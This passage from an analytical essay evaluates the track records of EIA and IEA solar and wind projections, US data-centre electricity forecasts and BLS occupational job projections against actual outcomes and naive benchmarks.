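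The assumption about the law explains most of the error for wind. The 2010 edition's projection was too high while the credit was in place, by 26% in 2012. It became too low in 2016, and the gap grew afterwards as Congress kept extending the credit and companies kept building.

Extensions of the solar tax credit can explain only part of the error in EIA's solar projections. In 2016, when the credit was still in force as EIA had assumed, solar plants generated 54.9 TWh, three times the projected 18.0 TWh. EIA notes that poor data on small rooftop systems before 2014 contributed to the gap, but an error that large, with the law unchanged, must come mostly from misjudged costs and uptake. By 2021 the error had grown to a factor of almost nine, and the extensions can account only for this later growth.

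Starting in 2015, EIA significantly changed its renewable inputs, and Congress extended the wind and solar tax credits that December. The projections then improved. The 2011 edition's five-year solar projection was too low by a factor of 3.2, and the 2016 edition's was too low by a factor of 1.4. The 2016 edition's wind projection for 2021 was 14% too high, so the errors were no longer all in one direction.

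### Flat projections in the IEA's outlooks

The IEA's *World Energy Outlook* presents several scenarios, which differ mainly in what governments do. In the 2017 and 2018 editions the central one was the New Policies Scenario, in which governments renew policies when they expire. Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, a blog post by an American energy researcher, discusses a well-known chart of this scenario's projections by the energy researcher Auke Hoekstra. The chart shows that each year the agency raised its starting point to match the world's actual solar installations, then projected that yearly installations would stay at about that level for decades.

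The world installed about 100 gigawatts (GW) of solar power in 2018 and more than 600 GW in 2025. The central scenario had about 100 GW of installations in 2040. The Sustainable Development Scenario, in which governments adopt much stronger climate policies, had about 200 GW in 2040, roughly a third of what was actually installed in 2025.

A flat projection makes the same forecast as the naive rule that additions stay as they are, so it can't do better than that rule. Extending past growth would have been closer, but too high. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) reports that solar output had grown by an average of 44% a year for 30 years. Applying that rate to the 100 GW added in 2018 gives almost 1,300 GW in 2025, about twice the actual figure, while the flat projection was too low by a factor of six.

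Researchers at LUT University in Finland reviewed every edition of the IEA's World Energy Outlook from 1993 to 2022, and Lopez, Keiner and Breyer summarised the results in pv magazine. The IEA's projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, but every edition underestimated solar growth. Even the most ambitious scenario in the 2022 edition, which reaches net-zero emissions by 2050, had solar additions peaking at 657 GW a year in 2040. By the researchers' count, the world installed 593 GW in 2024.

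These are the main IEA figures for solar added per year:

| IEA publication | Projection | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| *World Energy Outlook* 2018, central scenario | about 100 GW a year for two decades | over 600 GW in 2025 |
| *World Energy Outlook* 2022, net-zero scenario | peak of 657 GW in 2040 | over 600 GW in 2025 |
| *World Energy Outlook* 2025, current policies | average of 540 GW a year to 2035 | over 600 GW in 2025 |
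| *Renewables 2025*, main forecast | over 500 GW in 2026 | about 550 GW expected |
| *Renewables 2026*, main forecast | 632 GW in 2030 | not due |

Hoekstra wrote in an opinion article in pv magazine USA that the agency answers such criticism by saying its scenarios show what would happen if governments added no new policies, and that it is not responsible if readers treat them as forecasts. He argued that the scenarios are still very wrong after allowing for this, because the agency's answer implies that governments add large unplanned subsidies every year, which they do not always do.

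Hoekstra has the stronger argument. Congress's extensions of the tax credits can partly explain EIA's error, but the IEA's central scenario already assumed that governments would renew their policies, so renewals cannot explain the IEA's error. New policies are also unlikely to explain it, because solar additions usually exceeded the projection in its first year, when new policies have had little time to take effect. The error probably came from how the model treated costs and growth, but Hoekstra said the agency did not show how its model worked, so outsiders could not check this.

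### Learning curves and limits on growth

The cost of solar panels has roughly followed a learning curve, also called Wright's law:

new cost = old cost × (new cumulative production ÷ old cumulative production)^(−b)

The exponent b sets how fast costs fall. The learning rate, the percentage by which cost falls with each doubling of cumulative production, is:

learning rate = 1 − 2^(−b)

If b is 0.322, the learning rate is 20%, so a panel that costs $100 when the world has made 500 GW of panels costs $80 at 1,000 GW and $64 at 2,000 GW. Koomey gives a historical rate of 20–25% for solar.

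These numbers show a contradiction in the IEA's flat projections. The world had installed roughly 500 GW by the end of 2018. Adding 100 GW a year would have doubled that to 1,000 GW by 2023 and doubled it again to 2,000 GW by 2033, making panels 36% cheaper at a 20% learning rate and 44% cheaper at 25%. Koomey asked why buyers would not install more panels each year if the price fell that much, and inferred that the agency treated policy as the main, and perhaps only, driver of solar growth.

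The same problem affected the research models that inform the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science. Way and colleagues examined 2,905 projections from nine modelling teams of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year, and every projection was below 6%. Costs actually fell by 15% a year, which adds up to 80% over ten years, compared with 23% at the average projected rate. The scenarios covered a range of climate policies, so policy assumptions cannot explain why every projection was so far off.

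Many of these models used learning curves but added two kinds of limit. A cost floor is the lowest cost a technology can reach, however much of it companies make. A growth limit caps how fast companies can build it. Modellers add these limits because many of the models calculate the cheapest energy system over several decades, assuming perfect knowledge of the future. With an unrestricted learning curve, the cheapest plan may be to build huge amounts of solar at once, faster than any real industry could expand, to make it cheap later.

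But modellers had little evidence for where to set the limits. Way and colleagues found that actual solar costs had repeatedly fallen below the floors, and they knew of no evidence that floors exist. Both kinds of limit lead to projections of higher costs and less solar. These effects reinforce each other, because less building means less learning, which keeps costs high and reduces building further.

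EIA's model has had similar limits. Koomey, who worked on a study of how the 1999 version treated wind power, recalls finding three levels of limits that held wind back even when the researchers added high carbon taxes. EIA has revised the model many times since, so this is evidence only about its early wind projections.

### Tests of cost forecasts

Two studies tested whether simple statistical methods would have done better. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compared them with expert elicitation, in which researchers ask specialists for a low, middle and high estimate of a future cost. The statistical methods extended past data with learning curves or with steady yearly falls in cost. Their ranges contained the actual 2019 cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, so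 they reflected the uncertainty better. But almost all the forecasts, statistical or expert, underestimated how far costs would fall.

Way and colleagues (2022) added a random element to the learning curve so that it gives a range of costs instead of a single figure. The width of the range depends on how irregular a technology's past costs have been and how many years of data exist. Earlier work had back-tested this method by making about 6,000 forecasts from past dates, using only the data available at the time, and comparing them with what happened. The forecasts covered 50 technologies and looked up to 20 years ahead. The errors were about as large as the method predicted.

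Way and colleagues repeated the test for four energy technologies. For solar, wind and batteries, most later costs fell within the 95% range. Electrolysers, which make hydrogen from water, had a short and irregular cost record. Their forecasts were less accurate, but the ranges were wide enough to reflect this.

These back-tests used the actual later production figures, which no forecaster would have had. They show that costs follow production fairly predictably, but not that anyone could have predicted production. The IEA and the research teams had to project both, so comparing their cost errors with the back-tests exaggerates the method's advantage. In 2010, other researchers published a forecast of 2020 solar costs based on a simple learning curve, which allows a fairer comparison. Way and colleagues report that this forecast was far more accurate than any made at the time with the IEA's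 or the research teams' models.

Way and colleagues chose the future production figures themselves, in three scenarios ranging from a fast switch to clean energy to almost no switch. Fixing production avoids a problem with most energy models, which let costs and production determine each other and so can turn small errors into large ones. But because production is an input, a government can't use the method to forecast how much solar power its grid will have to handle.

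The learning curve doesn't prove that production causes costs to fall. A rule in which costs fall by a fixed percentage each year does about as well in back-tests, because production of successful technologies tends to grow exponentially, which makes the two rules give similar results. Subsidies for early buyers make a technology cheaper for everyone later if production drives costs down, but not if costs fall with time anyway. Either rule would have given better solar forecasts than an assumed fall of 2.6% a year.

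### Nuclear power

A modeller who applied solar's learning rate to every technology would make new mistakes. Way and colleagues found that the inflation-adjusted costs of most technologies stay roughly constant. Coal, oil and gas cost about as much as they did 140 years ago, because better drilling and mining have only made up for the move to less accessible deposits. Capturing carbon dioxide and storing it underground has not become cheaper in 50 years of commercial use. Nuclear power has become more expensive, even though it grew about as fast in the 1970s as solar and wind have recently.

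EIA's nuclear projections had an average error of 3.9%, the lowest of the six power sources it scored. Reactors run steadily for decades, so most of the 2021 output came from plants that already existed when EIA made its projections, which made it easier to project. The projections were less accurate about changes in output. The 2007 edition projected that nuclear output would rise by 9% between 2015 and 2021, but it fell by 2%. EIA attributes its nuclear errors mainly to late decisions about individual plants, such as retirements, licence extensions and state subsidies.

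Past costs are a useful guide to which technologies will keep getting cheaper, because rates of improvement tend to persist. They are much less useful for new technologies with only a few years of data, where forecasters often need the most help. The back-tests may also make the learning curve look more reliable than it is, since they include only technologies with long records of costs and production, which failed technologies rarely have.

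### The IEA's forecasts since 2025

The IEA also publishes an annual *Renewables* report, with forecasts for about the next five years. These are easier to score than scenarios, because the agency presents them as what it expects. In October 2025 it forecast that solar additions would slow between 2026 and 2028 because of policy changes in China and the United States (pv magazine USA, *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth*, 2025). It put additions at almost 600 GW in 2025 and just over 500 GW in 2026 (TaiyangNews, *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*). It also cut its forecast of American solar growth to 2030 by almost 40%, or about 140 GW (PV Tech, *Solar PV to drive 80% of global renewables growth by 2030*).

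The forecast for 2025 was close, but it was made when most of the year had already passed. The IEA first counted 605 GW for 2025 (pv magazine USA's *Solar PV led world energy demand growth in 2025* (2026)) and now counts 634 GW, so differences in counting can be as large as the forecast error.

The IEA's forecast that solar additions would fall in 2026 was a test of its skill, and so far it has done well. *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* (Øvrebø, 2026) reports that the agency now expects 547 GW of new solar capacity, down 14% and the first fall in over a decade. The research company BloombergNEF was still forecasting 649 GW in August 2026, then cut its figure to 556 GW in November. Both attribute the fall to China, which now makes solar and wind producers sell at market prices far below what they used to receive. The IEA based its forecast of a fall on this policy, so its success is better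 evidence of skill than another flat forecast would have been.

The longer-term forecasts still show nearly flat annual additions. The IEA's *Renewables 2026* forecasts 3,600 GW of new solar from 2026 to 2031 (Touriño Jacobo, 2026, *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*), an average of 600 GW a year. The *World Energy Outlook* 2025 projects that additions will stall at around the 2024 level under current policies, mainly because grids will have difficulty absorbing more solar, according to pv magazine.

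Readers have reason to doubt these flat projections, since so many earlier ones failed. But there is more evidence for a limit on solar growth now than there was in 2018. BloombergNEF found that several large markets are approaching saturation, where operators have to switch off solar plants for more hours to protect the grid and the plants' power sells for less. Batteries could relax that limit, and the IEA expects the world to add about 135 GW of them a year to 2035. Lopez and colleagues argue that the agency's model underestimates how much solar the grid can take because it leaves out home batteries and electric cars that feed power back to the grid.

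One forecast is that the world will reach 1,000 GW of new solar a year between 2025 and 2030. For 2030, the IEA forecasts 632 GW and BloombergNEF 658 GW. Annual installations would have to grow by about 16% a year from the 2026 level to reach 1,000 GW by 2030.

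## Electricity use by data centres

American electricity use fell far short of EIA's older projections. After 15 nearly flat years, it has grown by an average of 2.1% a year for five years, according to EIA. The agency expects data centres to be a major reason for further growth. A data centre is a building or room full of servers, the computers that run websites, store company records and now run AI models. Government researchers have forecast American data centres' electricity use since 2007. Their first forecast was much too high, and their second was too low.

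### The bottom-up method

Nobody meters all the country's data centres together, so researchers build up the total from the equipment inside them:

electricity use = (servers × average power per server × hours in a year + storage and network equipment) × overhead

The overhead is a site's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. At an overhead of 2.0, cooling and power losses use one kilowatt-hour for every kilowatt-hour of computing.

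*Report to Congress on Server and Data Center Energy Efficiency* (Brown, Masanet and colleagues, 2007) used this method for the EPA. It estimated that the United States had 10.6 million ordinary servers in 2006, drawing an average of 225 watts each, or 20.9 TWh a year in total. Larger machines used 3.7 TWh, and storage and network equipment used 6.2 TWh. Doubling the sum to account for overhead gave 61 TWh, or 1.5% of the country's electricity.

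Newer versions also calculate how power depends on how busy a server is:

average power = working power × share of time busy + idle power × (1 − share of time busy)

A hypothetical AI server might draw 7 kilowatts when working and 2 when idle. It would average 6 kilowatts if it trained models and was busy 80% of the time, but 3 if it answered users' questions (inference) and was busy 20% of the time.

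The server counts come from market research firms, mainly the International Data Corporation (IDC), which also forecasts sales. Brown and colleagues looked only five years ahead because the sales forecasts went no further.

Later estimates of how much electricity data centres actually used rely on the 2007 forecast's method with newer inputs, and often come from the same people. Jonathan Koomey co-wrote the forecast and wrote the main reassessment of it. Comparing the forecast with a later estimate would therefore not reveal an error common to both. For example, *Growth in Data Center Electricity Use 2005 to 2010* (Koomey, 2011) mentions anecdotal evidence that 10–30% of the servers in many data centres draw power but do no work, and sales-based counts probably miss them.

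### The 2007 forecast

Data centres' electricity use more than doubled between 2000 and 2006. Brown and colleagues projected that it would reach 125 TWh in 2011 if past trends continued, or 107 TWh if the efficiency improvements already under way also continued.

*United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2016) estimated that data centres used 70 TWh in 2014, after growth of only 4% in four years, which implies about 68 TWh in 2011. The lower of the two projections for 2011 was about 39 TWh too high, an error of more than half. Assuming that use would stay at its 2006 level would have missed by only about 7 TWh, so the projection's skill was about −5 (1 − 39/7).

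Koomey's reassessment covers 2010 and shows which inputs were wrong. It estimates that analysts in 2007 expected data centres to use 108 TWh in 2010, almost the same as the EPA report's projection from past trends.

| 2010 | Expected in 2007 | Koomey's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary servers | 15.4 million | 11.5 million |
| Average power of each | 258 watts | 219–258 watts |
| Overhead | 2.0 | 1.83–1.92 |
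| Total electricity use | 108 TWh | 67–86 TWh |

Koomey concluded that the main cause of the error was the smaller number of servers. Correcting the server counts lowers the total from 108 to 89 TWh. Then holding power per server at its 2005 level lowers it to 74 TWh, and using the lower overhead lowers it to 67 TWh. Koomey did not know in 2011 whether power per server had stopped rising, but Shehabi and colleagues later found that it had stayed fairly constant since 2005. On that evidence, power per server explains almost as much of the error as the number of servers.

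One reason for the smaller number was virtualisation, software that lets one machine do the work of several. Ordinary servers in 2007 typically used 5–15% of their processing capacity but drew 60–90% of their maximum power, so replacing several of them with one busy machine saved a lot of electricity. Brown and colleagues described this trend but assumed it would reduce the number of servers by less than 8% by 2011.

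The 2008 financial crisis also cut purchases. The forecasters could not have known about it, although they did know about virtualisation. Koomey inferred that the crisis hit the American market harder than the rest of the world, because correcting the server counts lowered the growth figure from 93% to 53% in the United States but only from 98% to 78% worldwide.

The move to very large "hyperscale" sites, which keep their servers busy and use little power for cooling, mostly came too late to explain this error. Koomey noted that companies' own data centres still held most servers in 2010. According to Shehabi and colleagues, almost all growth in server shipments after 2010 went to hyperscale sites, which helps explain why electricity use then stayed flat.

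### The 2016 forecast

In 2016, Shehabi and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a Department of Energy laboratory that had also led the EPA study, projected that data centres' electricity use would stay almost flat, at 73 TWh in 2020. They expected 40% more servers in 2020 than in 2010. They assumed that server shipments would grow by 3% a year, compared with 15% a year in the early 2000s, and that efficiency would keep improving. They calculated that data centres would have needed over 600 TWh more across the decade without the efficiency improvements made after 2010.

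The projection was about right at first, as industry estimates of use in 2017 were 60–80 TWh. For 2020, the forecast's target year, EIA's figures imply that servers alone used about 50 TWh, which suggests a total of roughly 80–100 TWh with cooling, storage and networks. The forecast was therefore too low by roughly 10–35%. Use then grew much faster, reaching 192 TWh in 2024 according to the laboratory's latest update, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026).

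The increase from around 70 TWh in 2017 to 192 TWh in 2024 is a factor of about 2.7. The update's figures divide it roughly as follows:

- The number of servers rose from 16.3 million in 2018 to 30.9 million in 2024, a factor of 1.9.
- Overhead fell from 1.55 to 1.45, a factor of 0.94.
- The remaining factor of about 1.5 comes mostly from power per server.

AI accounts for much of the rise in power. AI servers contain accelerators, which are chips that do many calculations in parallel. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), and the rest are chips that companies such as Google design for themselves. Smith and colleagues expect the average server with eight GPUs to draw over 4 kilowatts in 2026, about 18 times as much as an ordinary server drew in 2006. The 2016 forecast extrapolated from a decade in which power per server had hardly changed.

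Most of the increase in the number of servers came from ordinary servers rather than those with accelerators for AI. Only 4.2 million of the 30.9 million servers in 2024 had accelerators, and the number without them had grown by more than 60% since 2018. Part of that growth came from owners keeping servers longer. The laboratory assumes that the average life of an ordinary server rose from 4.4 years in 2019 to 5.7 years in 2023, which alone would eventually raise the number in use by 30%.

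### The newest projections

In the *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Shehabi, Smith and colleagues (2024) estimated that US data centres used 176 TWh in 2023 and projected that they would use 325–580 TWh in 2028, or 6.7–12.0% of the country's electricity. They calculated the ends of the range by setting every uncertain input to its lowest value and then to its highest, and gave no central figure.

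The 2026 update has one. Its reference case is 464 TWh in 2028, near the middle of the earlier range, and 649 TWh in 2030. It also tests inputs separately:

| Change from the reference case | Use in 2030 |
|---|---|
| 15% fewer accelerators | 578 TWh |
| 15% more custom chips | 664 TWh |
| AI servers last four years instead of five | 590 TWh |
| Inference servers busier, and drawing more power when idle | 782 TWh |
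| All inputs at their lowest or highest | 521–843 TWh |

The largest uncertainty is how much of their capacity inference servers use. The 2024 report assumed 40%. Industry experts then told the laboratory that the true figure was much lower, because companies install enough servers for the busiest hours, so the update assumes that utilisation will reach only 20% by 2030.

EIA has far fewer forecasts to check against outcomes, because it first reported data-centre servers separately from other commercial computing in its 2026 outlook. EIA's *Data center server energy use grows across the commercial building stock* (2026) gives electricity use in 2050 for servers alone as 446 TWh in the baseline and 818 TWh in a case with high electricity demand. In the baseline, EIA assumes that the average power draw of servers falls by an extra 10% every three years after 2040, which accounts for about half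 the gap between the two cases.

The laboratory and EIA disagree about how soon electricity use will grow. The laboratory's reference case implies about 425 TWh for servers alone in 2030, nearly as much as EIA's baseline shows for 2050.

Their near-term figures are also hard to reconcile. The laboratory's growth rates imply that data centres used about 234 TWh in 2025 and will use about 302 TWh in 2026, a rise of 68 TWh. Reuters' *US power use to beat record highs in 2026 and 2027* (2026) reports EIA's June forecast that total US electricity use would rise by 76 TWh in 2026, from 4,195 to 4,271 TWh. Both can be right only if all other electricity use grows by just 8 TWh or so.

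### Requests for grid connections

Before a data centre can draw power from the grid, its developer must ask a utility for a connection of a given size. These requests are a poor guide to electricity use, although they give utilities an earlier warning of demand than chip sales do.

A developer can request grid connections in several places for one project, and can do so before finding a customer or finance. Suppose a company wants one 500-megawatt site and applies to three utilities. The requests total 1,500 megawatts, but each utility may not know about the other two. If the company builds one site and uses half its connection on average, demand averages 250 megawatts, a sixth of the total requested. If the project fails, demand is zero.

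The laboratory estimates that data centres currently use half of their connection capacity, because operators want spare capacity for breakdowns and maintenance. On that basis, the 649 TWh projected for 2030 requires 148 gigawatts (GW) of connections. Assuming that sites drew the full 148 GW all year would give about 1,300 TWh, twice the projection. Connection figures can also understate demand, since some companies may build their own power plants and never request a connection.

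Smith and colleagues say that data centres will use 649 TWh in 2030, or 11.8% of American electricity. The total behind that share, about 5,500 TWh, comes from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which compiles forecasts from utilities and grid operators, and it may be too high. Reaching it from EIA's latest forecast for 2027 would take growth of 8% a year for three years. If data centres used only 649 TWh of it, all other demand would have to grow by 24% between 2024 and 2030. More likely, the utilities expect far more data centres than the laboratory does, and some of those are speculative. With a total nearer to EIA's projections, 649 TWh would be about 14% of the country's electricity.

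### Private data and efficiency

Chip sales are firmer evidence than connection requests, since buyers have usually paid for the chips. But orders cover only the next six months to two years, and companies that design their own accelerators rarely disclose how many they install. IDC has only worldwide figures for those chips, so the laboratory's reference case assumes they are all in the United States, although Google runs some of its own chips in Asia and Europe.

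IDC also revises its forecasts heavily. Since the 2024 report, it has cut its estimates of accelerator shipments in 2030 by as much as half but raised its forecast of the revenue from them, because manufacturers are selling fewer, more powerful chips. A model that lowered the number of chips without raising the power each one uses would badly underestimate electricity use.

Experts disagree about how much power an idle server uses. Measurements at Brookhaven National Laboratory showed that it draws 20% of its maximum power, and an engineer at a large chipmaker confirmed that figure. Other industry experts thought it could reach 50% where operators keep machines ready to respond quickly. Data-centre companies could settle the question from their own records.

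Better efficiency may not reduce total electricity use, which equals the number of computations multiplied by the energy each one takes. If new chips halve the energy per computation, the total falls only if the number of computations less than doubles, and cheaper computing encourages people to use more of it. Efficiency roughly kept pace with demand from 2010 to 2014, but Smith and colleagues find that demand has grown faster than efficiency in recent years. Bottom-up models take the number of chips from sales forecasts, so they include the extra use caused by cheaper computing only if the market analysts allowed for it.

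### Whether the current forecasts are too high or too low

The forecasts made so far, in TWh, are:

| Forecast | Target year | Forecast | Outcome | Outcome ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues, 2007 | 2011 | 107 | about 68 | 0.6 |
| Shehabi and colleagues, 2016 | 2020 | 73 | roughly 80–100 | 1.1–1.4 |
| Shehabi and colleagues, 2024 | 2028 | 325–580 | not due | |
| Smith and colleagues, 2026 | 2030 | 649 | not due | |
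| EIA, 2026, servers only | 2050 | 446–818 | not due | |

Several things suggest that use in 2030 will fall short of 649 TWh. The 2007 forecast also extended a period of rapid growth, and Koomey recalls an earlier scare, set off by a 1999 *Forbes* article, in which people greatly overestimated computers' electricity use. The laboratory has already lowered its estimates for 2023 and 2024, mostly because companies received fewer GPUs than it had thought. Its projection leaves out limits on chip supply and grid power. Texas has paused the connection of new data-centre projects, and by September EIA had cut its forecast of total American electricity use in 2027 from 4,397 to 4,349 TWh, which reduced the growth it expected in that year by more than a third.

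The 2016 forecast supports the opposite view, since a new kind of chip quickly made its cautious figure obsolete. Recent forecasts have also tended to rise. In early 2025 the IEA used a broadly similar method to project that American data centres would use about 430 TWh in 2030, and the laboratory's figure a year later is about 50% higher. If inference servers are busier and draw more power when idle, as in the laboratory's side case, use would be 21% higher with no extra chips.

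The evidence for a shortfall is somewhat stronger, mainly because the laboratory's figures imply that data centres will account for nearly all the growth in national demand that EIA expects this year. That argument depends on EIA's forecast, which could be too low.

The lower limit of the laboratory's published range of 521–843 TWh is probably too high. Applying the errors of the 2007 and 2016 forecasts to 649 TWh gives a range of about 410–890 TWh. Two errors are little evidence for a range, but the IEA's projection is also below 521 TWh, as is the bottom of the range of about 390–800 TWh from the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body.

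### The cost of an error

Brown and colleagues expected data centres' peak demand to rise from 7 to 12 GW by 2011, which would have required ten more power plants. Electricity use grew by only about 10%, so one or two plants would have been enough.

The amounts of electricity involved are now much larger. The high and low ends of the laboratory's range for 2030 differ by 322 TWh, about what 37 large nuclear reactors would produce running all year. If utilities build for the high end and the data centres are not built, other customers may have to pay for the unused plants and lines for decades. EIA also finds that average generation costs rise when the demand does arrive, because suppliers have to recover the cost of new plants.

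If utilities build too little, new sites have to wait for connections, prices rise for everyone, and the grid has less spare capacity on the hottest days. Companies can respond by building their own gas plants, which may cost more than a shared supply. AI servers last about five years, so a data centre's owner can change plans long before a utility has recovered the cost of a plant built to serve it. Even if a forecast gets the amount of demand right, an error in timing can be expensive. A utility that built enough to meet the laboratory's 2030 figure would have to pay for idle plants for up to 20 years if demand followed EIA's baseline.

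## American job projections by occupation

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) has published numerical job projections since 1960 and has later checked the accuracy of many of them. This record is long enough to distinguish systematic errors from chance, unlike the record for data centres, which rests on two forecasts. BLS now projects ten years ahead for more than 800 occupations and intends the results for career planning, training and policy.

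### From the labour force to the staffing table

BLS's *Employment Projections*, a chapter of the agency's methods handbook, describes a six-step projection method. BLS first projects the labour force from population and participation rates. It then uses a commercial model of the economy to calculate total output (GDP) from that labour force and an assumed growth in output per hour. The calculation assumes full employment, meaning that everyone who wants work in the target year has it, apart from normal job-changing.

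Next, analysts divide GDP among the goods and services that households, businesses and governments buy, relying mostly on past spending patterns. Each purchase also creates work at suppliers, since a car needs steel and steel needs iron ore. An input-output table tracks these links:

industry output = D × (I − B × D)^(−1) × final demand

B lists what each industry buys to make a dollar of output, D shows which industries make each product, and I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. The inverse adds up output along the whole supply chain. If every dollar of output required 40 cents of supplies, a dollar of final demand would create 1 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or about $1.67, of output.

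The fifth step turns output into jobs. For each industry, BLS fits an equation that relates total hours worked to output, wages relative to the product's price, and a time trend. It then divides the hours by the average hours per job to get the number of jobs. BLS's *Industry Projections Evaluation* explains that the figures for about 300 industries must add up to the total from the model of the whole economy.

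Finally, BLS applies a staffing table, which gives each occupation's share of the jobs in each industry:

jobs in an occupation = sum over all industries of (jobs in the industry × the occupation's share)

### Where a new technology enters

Analysts can allow for technology at several steps. They choose the growth in output per hour, and the time trend in the hours equations extends past labour savings into the future. They can also change an industry's productivity if they expect a break with the past. Only the staffing table shows which workers a technology affects, so analysts apply their judgements about particular technologies mainly there.

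BLS looks for changes in what an industry produces, which firms employ the workers, how much each worker produces, which occupation does a task, and whether a person or a machine does it. Analysts read articles, interview experts and study past data, then combine their findings into one number for the change in an occupation's share. BLS generally makes these adjustments conservatively, where it finds convincing evidence.

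A cautious estimate of how much a technology will reduce an occupation's share of jobs can make a projection much too high, even when the industry forecast is right. In an invented example, bookkeepers hold 50,000 of an industry's 1 million jobs (5%), and analysts correctly forecast that the industry will grow by 10%. If they expect new software to cut the bookkeepers' share to 4.5%, they project 49,500 bookkeepers. If the share instead falls to 3%, the industry will employ 33,000, and the projection will be 50% too high.

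The model's structure also limits the effects a technology can have in the projections. Occupations' shares of each industry's jobs must add up to 100%, so any share bookkeepers lose goes to the industry's other occupations. Across the economy, the labour force largely determines the number of jobs, so BLS never projects an overall labour shortage or surplus. The projections could not show a technology putting millions of people permanently out of work unless analysts changed their assumptions about the labour force or full employment.

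### The 2014–24 evaluation

BLS's *Occupational Projections Evaluation* reports that the agency correctly projected whether an occupational group would grow or shrink 86% of the time. This is an easy test when the economy is adding jobs. Of the 22 major groups, 18 grew, so projecting growth for every group would have been right 82% of the time. The 86% is also hard to reconcile with BLS's other counts. The agency projected that two groups would shrink, and four actually shrank, so it would have been right about 16, 18 or 20 groups, but 86% of 22 is about 19.

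The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projected average employment growth of 6.5% over the decade to 2024, but actual growth was 12.9%. Employment in 2024 was therefore only 6% higher than projected, even though BLS missed half of the growth.

To test whether it projected the mix of jobs correctly, BLS adds up the absolute differences between each occupation's projected and actual shares of total employment. If three occupations have projected shares of 50%, 30% and 20% and actual shares of 45%, 30% and 25%, the differences add up to 10 points. Half of that, 5%, is the share of jobs that were in a different occupation from the one projected. Because the measure uses shares, errors in projected total employment have little effect on it.

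For detailed occupations, the errors summed to 19.6 points for BLS and 21.1 for a naive benchmark that assumes no change in shares. BLS was closer than the benchmark for 475 occupations and further away for 345. The skill formula used for roads and electric cars gives BLS a score of 0.07 (1 − 19.6/21.1). For the 22 major groups, the errors summed to 9.6 points for BLS and 11.5 for the benchmark, a skill of 0.17.

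The benchmark's error for a group is simply the amount by which the group's share changed, so the two errors together show how much of the change BLS foresaw. These are the figures for some major groups, in percentage points:

| Group | Change in share, 2014–24 | BLS error |
|---|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | 2.07 | 1.44 |
| Management | 2.11 | 2.17 |
| Sales | 1.69 | 1.55 |
| Production | 0.84 | 0.29 |
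| Construction and extraction | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Healthcare practitioners | 0.55 | 0.04 |

BLS foresaw almost all of the 2014–24 change for healthcare practitioners, but only about a third for office workers and a twelfth for sales workers. Its projection for managers was slightly worse than the benchmark.

### Why the margin is so small

Heppner (2024) argues in *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?* that BLS projections are too cautious. The paper finds that the agency often gets the direction of change right but has historically underestimated the total change in the mix of jobs by a factor of two to three. The office figures fit this finding well.

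Projecting changes that were too small cannot fully explain BLS's errors, though. If BLS had projected only a third of the true change in every occupation's share, its summed error would have been two-thirds of the benchmark's. The actual figure was 93%, so many of the projected share changes must have gone the wrong way or been far too large. An occupation can grow, as projected, and still lose share because others grow faster. In its evaluation of its 2008–18 projections, BLS reports that it correctly identified which occupations would grow faster than the economy only 52% of the time.

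Measurement error also narrows the margin between BLS and the benchmark, because it adds to both scores. The official occupation codes changed in 2018, so BLS used past employment ratios to match old codes to new ones for the 2014–24 comparison, according to its *Methods of Projections Evaluation*. Any mistakes in the matching count against both. In its 2012–22 evaluation, BLS left out occupations without a one-to-one match.

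### Evaluations since the 1960s

The projections have not clearly improved since the 1960s. The table uses the evaluations above and two that are not part of BLS's current series. *The quality of BLS projections* (Rosenthal 1999) reviewed the agency's record up to 1995, and *Evaluating BLS labor force, employment, and occupation projections for 2000* (Stekler and Thomas 2005) tested the next decade's projections against naive rules.

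| Projection | Direction right | Mean absolute error in employment | Skill against no change in shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–75 | 84% | 20.8% | – |
| 1970–80 | 78% | 22.4% | – |
| 1980–90 | 81% | 21.1% | – |
| 1984–95 | 72% | 24.0% | – |
| 1988–2000 | – | 45.2% | 0.09 |
| 2008–18 | 78% | – | 0.07 |
| 2014–24 | 86% | – | 0.07 |

The rows cover different sets of occupations, and small occupations have much larger percentage errors. Weighting the 1988–2000 errors by employment reduces the average from 45.2% to 15.0%.

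Most of BLS's early mistakes about direction were projections of growth for occupations that then shrank. These made up 80 of the 96 mistakes about direction in the 1984–95 projections. Rosenthal thought analysts were reluctant to project declines, as they expected only 39 occupations to shrink in that edition. They later corrected for this, and the 1996–2006 edition projected declines in 125 occupations.

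In the 1960s and 1970s, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) used a simpler method. Its analysts extended the trend in each occupation's share of employment from the 1950 and 1960 censuses unless they had a reason to expect something else. In *How Accurate Are Recent BLS Occupational Projections?*, Bishop and Carter (1991) found that the average errors were 45–59% lower than if the analysts had assumed that all major occupational groups would grow at the same rate.

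BLS then moved to a new survey of employers, which had too little history to show trends, so in most cases analysts held the staffing shares constant. The projections published in 1981 had an average error of 13.3% for major groups. Extending each group's 1972–80 trend to 1989 would have cut the error to 6.5%. The comparison slightly favours the trend, because it used data up to 1980 while the BLS projections started from 1978 data.

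BLS had expected professional, technical and managerial jobs to provide 28% of job growth between 1978 and 1990, but by 1989 they had provided 52%. It expected 34% from factory operatives, labourers, farm labourers and service workers, who provided 9%. Bishop and Carter suspected that the microcomputer and the trade deficit had together sped up the shift to skilled work. The trend rule also missed part of the microcomputer's effect because businesses had bought only 600,000 by 1980, too few for past data to show that they would slow the growth of clerical jobs. According to Bishop and Carter, the staff knew that large changes were possible but saw projecting them as "going out on a limb".

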